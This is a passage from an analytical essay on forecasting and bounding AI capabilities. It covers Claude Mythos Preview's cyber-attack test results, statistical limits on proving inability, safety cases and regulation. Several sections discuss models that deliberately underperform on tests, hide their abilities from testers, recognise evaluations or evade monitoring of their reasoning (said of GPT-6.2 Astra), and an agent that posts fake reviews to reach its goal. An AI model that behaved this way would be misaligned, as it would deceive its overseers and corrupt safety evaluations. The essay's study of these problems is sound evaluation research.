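where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a lead of 400 points, the stronger player should score 0.91 per game, and with a lead of 800 points, 0.99. Somebody who barely knows the rules can look up two ratings and predict the result with great confidence, while having almost no idea what the next move will be.

This may be unavoidable, because exact prediction seems to require equal skill. If a club player could name the move Deep Blue would make in every position, they could play those moves and be as strong as Deep Blue.

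But the club player could run a copy of the program on an equally fast computer, enter the position, and predict whatever move the copy makes. If the program always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, every prediction will be right, and the club player needs no skill at chess. The argument therefore fails for the person alone, though it holds for the person and the computer together, which can play as well as Deep Blue. Any method that predicts every move must contain the skill somewhere, but the skill can be in a machine that the forecaster doesn't understand.

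Nobody can copy a model before it exists, so copying doesn't solve the problem of predicting a new model. After training, a copy shows what the model does in the situations somebody gives it. This is nearly all a forecaster needs in chess, because the board and the clock are almost the whole situation. To predict what an AI agent will do during a week of work, the forecaster would also need to reproduce the websites it visits and the replies it gets from people.

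Most forecasters don't need an exact prediction. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* separates the "base" problem, which the AI system has to solve, from the "alt" problem of predicting whether it will succeed. The alt problem can be far easier than the base problem. ADeLe's random forests could predict fairly well which questions GPT-4o would get right, though they couldn't answer any of the questions. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* adds that predicting every step may not be desirable, because people want AI systems to produce things that people can't produce themselves.

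The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the stronger claim that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans, even if they know its goals. He argues by contradiction that anyone who could do this would be as intelligent as the system, so the system would not be smarter than they are. He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that an observer's surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between them and the system. He measures surprise by how much the observer's beliefs change when they see what the system does.

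The copy example limits this claim too. Yampolskiy could reply that running a copy isn't really prediction, but then he is claiming only that nobody can predict every action without using something equally capable, which is plausible but much weaker. The proof also treats intelligence as a single quantity, so it is unclear how the proof applies to a system that is better than people at mathematics but worse at keeping track of login details.

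The rule of thumb fails in simple cases. Anyone with a second calculator can predict what a perfect calculator will output, and a coin toss is unpredictable even though a coin has no intelligence. Most importantly for predicting what a system can do, the proof is about specific actions. A forecaster may still be able to estimate the chance that a model will prove a theorem, even one the forecaster could never have proved.

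### What the rules of chess leave out

Uncertainty about Deep Blue's moves was harmless largely because of the rules of chess. No legal position allows more than 218 moves, and most allow a few dozen. A spectator who can't predict the next move can still list every possibility. The game must end in a win, a loss or a draw, and no move affects anything outside it.

Most of what people ask general systems to do has no such rules. Suppose a shop tells an AI agent to raise its average customer rating from 4.0 to 4.5. The agent might suggest faster delivery, ask satisfied customers to write reviews, or post fake reviews. A prediction that the rating would reach 4.5 would be right in all three cases, but the shop's owner would care a great deal which method the agent used. OpenAI's boat-racing program was a small example of this problem.

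Confidence about the result is also harder to justify outside chess. A rating of 2,800 summarises many games played under the same rules, so it is good evidence about the next game. A general system has no such record for a kind of task it has never done.

A very general machine can still have knowable limits. Turing's universal machine is as general as a computer can be, and Turing proved a limit on what it can compute. A language model's limits are harder to establish because they depend on its particular weights and the software around it.

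### The cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to selected organisations. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that is strong across the board but "strikingly capable" at computer security. The model is a useful test of how much a general model's abilities can surprise people, because the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had been measuring AI models' cyber abilities since 2023.

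AISI estimates how long an expert would take to do each task in a set of security exercises. It then calculates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, the result was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for the best models. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

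Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. The tasks were too easy to show by how much. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth once AISI removed the limit on tokens. The task lengths are also uncertain, because AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

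Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and extended the trend since early 2025. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 per cent interval from three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from one to five. On these figures, a forecaster who had extended the trend would have expected a model as capable as Mythos Preview around November 2026.

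AISI also tests models on simulated company networks, which it calls ranges. The model starts with access to the network and has to carry out a long attack on its own. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, the second of which is the one that Anthropic gave to selected organisations:

| Model | "The Last Ones", completed attacks | "Cooling Tower", completed attacks |
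|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The jump looks smaller if we count steps instead of completed attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that on "The Last Ones", Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and the early version of Mythos Preview an average of 22. Schaeffer and colleagues made a similar point about arithmetic. But completed attacks matter more here, because an attacker who needs control of the whole network gets little from the first 16 steps.

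Ten attempts are also too few to compare models precisely. A model with a 45 per cent chance of completing the attack would succeed three times or fewer in about a quarter of ten-attempt tests, and six times or more in about a quarter. The difference between the two versions on "The Last Ones" could therefore be luck, although the later version's success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely.

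From these results, AISI concludes that Mythos Preview is at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks once it has access. The ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI can't say whether the model could attack a well-defended network. The scores also aren't an upper bound on what it can do in the ranges themselves, because performance was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

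Anthropic apparently did not set out to produce these abilities. *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), a personal blog post, quotes the company's description of them as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks at all, which the quotation doesn't support. A model trained to write and repair code will learn a lot about the faults that attackers use, whether or not anyone calls it security training. Outsiders can't inspect the training data, so they have to rely on Anthropic's account of what it intended.

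The general explanation has some independent support. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI also sees cyber abilities as increasingly a by-product of progress in areas such as programming and autonomy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks, as we would expect if cyber abilities had improved as part of a broader improvement.

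### A new ability or a misjudged trend

Whether Mythos Preview had a new ability depends partly on which skill we mean. Epoch AI separates finding weaknesses in software from developing ways to exploit them. The evidence of a jump is strong for developing exploits. In Anthropic's tests, earlier models rarely produced an exploit that let an attacker run any code they liked, while Mythos Preview often did.

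The evidence on finding weaknesses is mixed. Among 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious weaknesses was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits to organisations that used Mythos Preview to find weaknesses, so they were searching much harder than before. On curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. The curl result suggests that earlier models may already have been able to find many of the weaknesses, and that the increase came largely from spending.

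Someone had already listed each of these abilities. AISI had the right tests before Mythos Preview existed, and had already seen progress on them. No model could do its expert-level exercises before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them. AISI's forecast was wrong about the speed. Its estimate of the doubling time had already fallen from eight months to 4.7 between November and February, so there was good reason to doubt that the newer figure would last.

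It is harder to tell whether Mythos Preview was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI said in May that this was unclear, and its trend is based on only a few models. If later models fall back towards the old trend, the jump was probably a one-off. Anthropic's next model in the series, Mythos 5, was only modestly better on cyber benchmarks in June. That is weak evidence for a one-off jump, because Mythos 5 came just two months after Mythos Preview.

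General training can also help forecasters, because it can improve related skills together. AISI calculates from METR's data that the length of software tasks that models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's own figure of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. If the two keep rising together, a developer who sees a large improvement in programming can expect one in cyber attacks and prepare tests for it, even without having trained the model for cyber attacks. This requires the developer to know beforehand that the two skills are related. People knew this about programming and computer security long before language models, but nobody has a list of all the other skills that better programming might improve.

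## Why an ability is hard to rule out

A developer who has chosen the right skills to test may still have to defend the hardest of the four claims, that a model can't do something. OpenAI made such a claim in July 2026 in the system card for its GPT-5.6 models, which describes their risks and how the company assessed them. It called the models "a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability" but put them below the highest level of its risk framework. In September, it put the next model, GPT-6 Astra, at that level. The July claim set an upper bound on the models' ability, so it needed quite different evidence from the September claim, which set a lower bound.

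### One success or every failure

Let c stand for the conditions a tester can vary, such as the prompt, the harness, the budget and any further training allowed. Let p(c) be the model's success rate at a task under those conditions, and δ the rate that counts as reliable. "The model can do the task" means that p(c) ≥ δ for at least one c, so "the model cannot do the task" means that p(c) < δ for every c. A tester can therefore show that the model has the ability by finding one set of conditions that works, but ruling it out requires accounting for every untried set, even after a million failures.

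Nobody can run every possible test, but a tester doesn't need to if one argument covers every case. Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem, for example, covers every possible program. Some upper bounds on what an AI system can do are easy to establish this way. A chess program whose only outputs are legal moves can't translate French. A language model can't reliably guess a random password that appears in neither its training data nor its input. These bounds hold even if nobody understands how the system works.

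Bounds like these seldom tell us much about skills. GPT-3, for example, performs roughly 350 billion arithmetic operations for each token it reads or writes. Given a ten-token question, it has performed about 4 trillion operations by the time it writes the first token of its answer, so it can't have finished a calculation that takes 500 trillion. If it first writes out about 1,500 tokens of working, it has performed enough operations, and if it can run code on another computer, the limit no longer matters. The bound holds only for a model that has to answer at once.

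### What 100 failures show

Suppose a model fails at all of 100 tasks that a tester has drawn at random from a larger set. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^100. That chance falls to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

If a model fails a task 100 times in a row, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate is below about 3 per cent. After n failures in a row, the limit is about 3/n, so 1,000 failures lower it to about 0.3 per cent. Showing that a model succeeds less than once in a million attempts would take about three million failures.

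A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time has a 13 per cent chance of failing every task in a 100-task test, so a test of this size could easily miss an ability that matters to someone who can keep trying.

The 3 per cent limit also holds only for that set of tasks and that harness. Testers could have repeated GPT-4 Turbo's first test on buffer overflows any number of times without discovering how much better it would do with Project Naptime's harness. More trials give a more precise success rate under the tested conditions, but they don't reduce uncertainty about untested ones.

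### Barnett and Thiergart's case against upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart argue that more thorough testing can't solve this problem. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found. Their starting premise, that better prompts, software or training can turn a model's failure into success, is hard to dispute. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo.

Their second premise is that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have found the best a model can do. If scores stop improving after weeks of work, the model may have reached its limit, or the testers may have run out of ideas. Several independent teams reaching the same plateau would be better evidence of a limit than one team doing so, but they might all have missed the same technique.

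The third premise concerns in-context learning, in which a model picks up a skill from material in its prompt. A model may manage some parts of a dangerous task and fail at others, and testers can't easily predict whether it would learn the missing parts in context. Barnett and Thiergart say that even a model that narrowly fails every part could reach the required level. This is plausible, but it gives much less reason to worry about a model that does no better than chance on any part.

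Barnett and Thiergart also point out that testers look only for abilities they have thought of, and that a system acting on its own might use abilities the testers failed to bring out. The system might even do badly in tests on purpose. They conclude that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on a system's abilities as long as they only observe its behaviour.

That seems right if an upper bound has to be a guarantee, but a failed test can still be useful evidence. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has some ability, and that the test would reveal the ability 90 per cent of the time if the model had it. If the model fails, the tester should lower the estimate to about 9 per cent. If the test would reveal the ability only 30 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 41 per cent. So the dispute is largely about how likely a test is to reveal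 an ability that exists, and if the second premise is true, nobody has a reliable way to estimate that probability.

Barnett and Thiergart concede that, to assess misuse, testers only need to know what attackers could get a model to do, not everything it could do under any conditions. It would therefore be enough for testers to be better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Testers can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further for the dangerous task.

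These advantages disappear if the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a government with large resources and secret expertise. Such a government, they add, might not bother with the model unless it could do something the government's own experts couldn't, or do their work far more cheaply. They think the 2024 evaluations did not meet the conditions. An assessment of misuse can also go out of date even if the model stays the same, because attackers can use harnesses that didn't exist during testing.

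### How a safety case argues for inability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and railways. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues use the term "inability argument" for safety arguments that a system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. In the same year, Arthur Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for making this kind of argument about cyber attacks. The developer lists the ways attackers might use the model, chooses test tasks that stand in for the skills they would need, specifies how to run the tests, and explains what the results imply about the original risk.

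An inability argument can cover attacks that nobody has tested if they all depend on the same step. For an attack that needs both step A and step B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

If the model completes step A in fewer than 3 per cent of attempts, it completes the whole attack in fewer than 3 per cent, however good it is at step B. The same limit applies to every attack that includes step A.

This only works if attackers can neither avoid the step nor do it themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 never completed AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones", though it got halfway on average. Its failure to finish is good evidence about what the model would do alone under those conditions, but weaker evidence about how much it would help a skilled person who could take over when it got stuck. The developer also has to assume that the list of attacks is complete, and that the testers got the model to perform at least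 as well as an attacker would.

Further training can make this last assumption more credible. If a model still fails after testers have trained it on good examples of the task, the failure is less likely to be due to an awkward prompt, an unfamiliar format or a habit of refusing. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tested this in 2024 with models they had trained to hide certain abilities. Training on a few good examples was often enough to bring the abilities back. When the researchers had no good examples but could mark the answers, rewarding correct ones often worked too.

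The method was less reliable without good examples. Barnett and Thiergart make the same point about abilities beyond those of people. Testers can train a model on known security flaws, but they have no examples of undiscovered kinds of flaw. An inability argument based on further training is therefore most convincing for tasks that people already know how to do.

### The best scores at a given level of compute

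Another way to look for a limit is to ask how well anyone has done with a given amount of computing power. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, analysed about 5,000 existing models and 2,000 that they tested themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that 98 per cent of models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed. Their formula is

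q(z) = y₀ + Lσ(a + βz),

where z is the base-10 logarithm of the compute and σ is the usual S-shaped curve. The number y₀ is the lowest level of the curve, L is its height, and a and β set its position and steepness. To keep most models below the curve, the fitting method penalises a model above it 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below.

The researchers then checked whether a curve fitted to one period's models still held for those of the next few months:

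| Benchmark | What it tests | Limit at 10²⁴ FLOPs | Held for later models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 82.8% | Less well in the first check |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70.0% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge in many subjects | 56.3% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | No, later models did better |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Yes |
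| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Yes |

"Yes" here means that the share of later models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. A share of 96 per cent would therefore count as a "yes", even though twice as many models would beat the limit as intended (4 per cent instead of 2). The average error across the six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that did not depend on compute. Accounting for compute clearly improves the predictions, though perhaps by less than one might expect from the smooth curves.

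In the study, models straight from pretraining were already close to the limit on tests of knowledge such as MMLU-Pro, but well below it on mathematics and following instructions. A forecaster should therefore leave more room for improvement after pretraining in mathematics than in knowledge.

These limits are useful for planning, but they aren't upper bounds on what a model can do. By design, 2 per cent of models fall above the curve, and those may be the ones that worry a regulator. The limits also depend on developers continuing to use methods like those in the data, under similar test conditions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new training method or a neglected family of models could exceed the estimates.

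### What Rice's theorem proves

In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used Turing's halting problem to argue that no program could decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. Their argument resembles a more general theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Under Rice's theorem, if a question about what a program computes has the answer "yes" for some programs and "no" for others, no general method can answer it correctly for every program. The theorem is relevant to setting upper bounds on a system's abilities, but it may not settle whether that can be done.

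No method can determine, for every program, whether it adds correctly. If one could, it could also be used to find out whether any program M stops on an input x. Somebody would write a new program N that takes two numbers, runs M on x, ignores the result, and then adds the numbers. N adds correctly if M stops on x, and otherwise never gets to the addition. Checking whether N adds correctly would therefore reveal whether M stops on x, and Turing proved that no method can do this for every M and x.

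Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving what a particular program can't do. A program that prints "hello" and stops can't add. Programmers have also proved much more interesting facts. In 2009 they proved that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. They had designed seL4 with the proof in mind, which is the kind of construction Flint recommends. The theorem also allows a general method that sometimes answers "don't know".

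Unlike the programs in the proof, a language model with a limit on the length of its input and output always stops. It also has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle somebody could run it on all of them, with every random choice it might make, and record what it can do. In practice, this would take far too long. If the model can write and run programs without any limit on time or memory, Rice's theorem becomes relevant again, though every real run has such limits. The theorem is a good reason not to expect one procedure to work for all AI systems, but it does not show that bounding what a particular system can do is impossible.

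### A tester who sees less than the model

Mahran (2026) argues mathematically in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that a test's usefulness depends on which differences the tester can perceive. Suppose the tester has red, green, blue and yellow cards but can't tell red from green. The tester effectively sorts the cards into three groups: red or green, blue, and yellow. Mathematicians call this a partition. Someone who can tell all four colours apart has a finer partition, because each of their groups fits inside one of the tester's.

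In what Mahran calls the echo test, the tester shows a card and the examinee has to return one that looks the same to the tester. An examinee who sees all four colours can always pass. They can answer a red card with a green one, since the tester can't tell the two apart. An examinee who can't tell blue from yellow has to give the same answer to both, so they will fail at least once if the tester shows both.

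Passing therefore shows that the examinee can distinguish at least as much as the tester, but not whether they can distinguish more. Mahran proves that no test this tester can mark would show more about what the examinee can distinguish. Failing doesn't establish an upper bound either, because an examinee who sees all four colours could answer exactly as if blue and yellow looked the same, and the tester couldn't detect this from the answers.

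The proofs depend on several assumptions:

- A reply depends only on what the examinee perceives in the current question, including any random number it uses, and not on memories of earlier questions.
- The reply reaches the tester unchanged. In the echo test, it must also be something the tester can perceive, which may not hold if a separate program does the marking.
- The tester tries every relevant case, which real testers can't do.
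- An examinee who hides what they can see knows how the tester perceives things, and can produce whatever replies the disguise requires.

The last assumption favours the model, since a real one may know little about its testers and might find it too hard to keep up an exact imitation over thousands of questions. The result shows what a tester can't rule out from behaviour alone, but not how often models imitate in this way. It still matters because Mahran concludes that a safety case based only on behaviour has to assume that the model cooperates.

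The theory is about telling things apart, which is necessary for many abilities but not sufficient. A program that copies its input passes the echo test perfectly but may be unable to do anything else. The same reasoning does set some upper limits on what a system can do. One version of BERT converts all text to lower case before processing it, so if it is given only the word "Polish" or "polish", it can't tell whether the word had a capital letter, no matter how somebody trains the rest of the network.

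Adding a second tester can help even if their eyesight is no better overall. If the second tester can tell red from green but not blue from yellow, the two together can distinguish all four colours. A third tester who sees the same differences as the first adds nothing. Mahran also predicts that if a model's concealment survives all attempts at elicitation, more effort on the model won't expose it, but a more discerning tester might. This is compatible with Greenblatt's results because further training changes the weights, and Mahran counts the retrained model as a different agent. The paper is a preprint, and researchers have not yet tested its predictions.

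### Evaluation awareness and GPT-6.2 Astra

It is less safe to assume that a model is cooperating if it can recognise a test, an ability called evaluation awareness. Such a model may still do its best, but if it behaves differently in tests, the results are a poor guide to what it will do elsewhere. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.92 for people. Models have improved a great deal since then.

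OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November 2026. According to passages that thezvi quotes from the card, the new model "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra" and was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. OpenAI had already mentioned "the limitations introduced by evaluation awareness" in the card for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. More signs don't necessarily mean more awareness, because a model might only have become more likely to mention that it suspects a test. A model can also recognise a test without showing any sign of it.

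Tests of GPT-6.2 Astra's biology abilities gave conflicting results. In thezvi's summary of the system card, scores fell slightly on OpenAI's tests for the High level of risk and rose slightly on its tests for the more serious Critical level. Two outside experts found the model weak at thinking of threats, but Sequitur Research, another outside tester, found large improvements. Turner (2026) explains in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that Sequitur measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could do on its own, using harmless organisms.

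The biosecurity organisation SecureBio reached a conclusion between these. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes but no distinct jump in the model, which it still described as OpenAI's latest flagship on 2 December. The model scored about 61 per cent on two versions of a virology test, roughly 3 points more than GPT-6 Astra, but did worse than its predecessor on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio left refused questions out of these scores and tested a version without biological safeguards, so refusals probably don't explain the mixed results.

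thezvi suspects that Astra recognised the tests and was less inclined to do well. That could be true, but there is a simpler explanation. SecureBio's knowledge tests mostly require answers to difficult questions, while Sequitur's requires a long series of actions. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company reports a gain of 9 points over GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific work carried out through a computer's command line. A model could well have improved at doing scientific work without learning many more facts about biology.

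Small differences in the scores may also come from the test conditions. In October, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on the specialised biology test from 61.6 to 59.2 per cent because SecureBio had let it search the web, which the comparison models could not do. That 2.4-point error is almost as large as the new model's gain in virology. To test thezvi's suspicion, researchers could put the same biology questions into ordinary-looking work and see whether the scores rise.

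Turner also describes two newer OpenAI tests meant to go beyond a fixed list of dangerous tasks. In Bio-Probe, the model reads a hypothesis and estimates how likely an unpublished experiment is to support it. In EUREKA-Bench, the model proposes new methods in computational biology, which are scored for both accuracy and novelty because OpenAI thinks scientific creativity could lead to threats that are hard to anticipate. This is a sensible response to the problem of unlisted abilities, though a high score would not show which threats to expect. Bio-Probe uses only 21 experimental results, so a few lucky answers could noticeably change a model's score.

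### Acting without an upper bound

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that as models improve, "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*. Developers still have to decide whether to release these models, and they can take precautions before anyone has shown that a model has a dangerous ability.

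In 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology because it could potentially help a novice cause severe harm, according to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). OpenAI said at the time that it had no definitive evidence that it could. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, it announced that Astra was its first model at that level.

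In August, OpenAI admitted that it had no convincing upper bound on the model's ability, and by September it claimed a lower bound. The August statement was enough to justify precautions, because waiting for a demonstration would have meant working with a possibly dangerous model under weaker controls. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a Critical rating requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

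Taken literally, "cannot rule out" applies to almost any ability of almost any model, so the phrase is useful only if developers reserve it for cases where the evidence is close to a threshold. Precautions also have drawbacks. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists precautions of stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring of sessions in which it uses tools. OpenAI at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers, which also kept the model's full abilities from many people who could have used them for defence. CNA reports that the company warned its security checks could slow or stop legitimate work.

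Another option is to add a safety margin to the measured score. GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra for approved biology organisations, has the same weights but refuses fewer questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports both models' results on a test of knowledge about biological risks. Astra refused 29.2 per cent of the questions and scored 63.3 per cent, while Rosalind refused 9.4 per cent and scored 78.3 per cent. Astra's score therefore understated what the weights could do by at least 15 points.

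OpenAI also recalculated Rosalind's score with every refusal counted as a correct answer. This raised it to 85 per cent, above the 80 per cent that the company uses as a guide to High capability. The adjustment assumes the worst about refusals, but it does not allow for a better harness or for questions that the model got wrong but could have got right. Like Drexler's engineers, the testers can add a margin only for sources of error they have thought of.

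A margin can also allow for progress between one test and the next. Barnett and Thiergart describe company policies that use a "safety buffer", in which testers look for an easier ability that should appear before the dangerous one, and test often enough to notice it in time. If the length of cyber task that models can do doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it would grow about 2.4-fold in six months, and a threefold buffer would be enough. But if a new model arrived seven months ahead of that trend, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Mythos Preview on a different measure, the growth would be about 6.8-fold, more than the buffer allows. Barnett and Thiergart add that the easier ability might not appear first, for example if one improvement in training produced both.

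The EU AI Act partly avoids these problems by using training compute to decide who has to provide evidence. If a model passes the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, its provider can argue that it is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but has to supply the evidence. This burden of proof is reasonable, since the provider has the best access to the model and can usually afford the tests.

Models below the threshold aren't necessarily safe, and the European Commission can designate them too. Under the Act, training compute includes further training and the production of synthetic data, but not the compute people use to run the model. With a technique that Davidson and colleagues would rate as worth five times the training compute on some benchmark, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs could match one trained with 10²⁵ on that benchmark. Pachocki's proposed limits on loss would have a similar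 gap. Regulators can check compute or loss without knowing which abilities a model has, but they still need tests to find out what people can do with models below the threshold.
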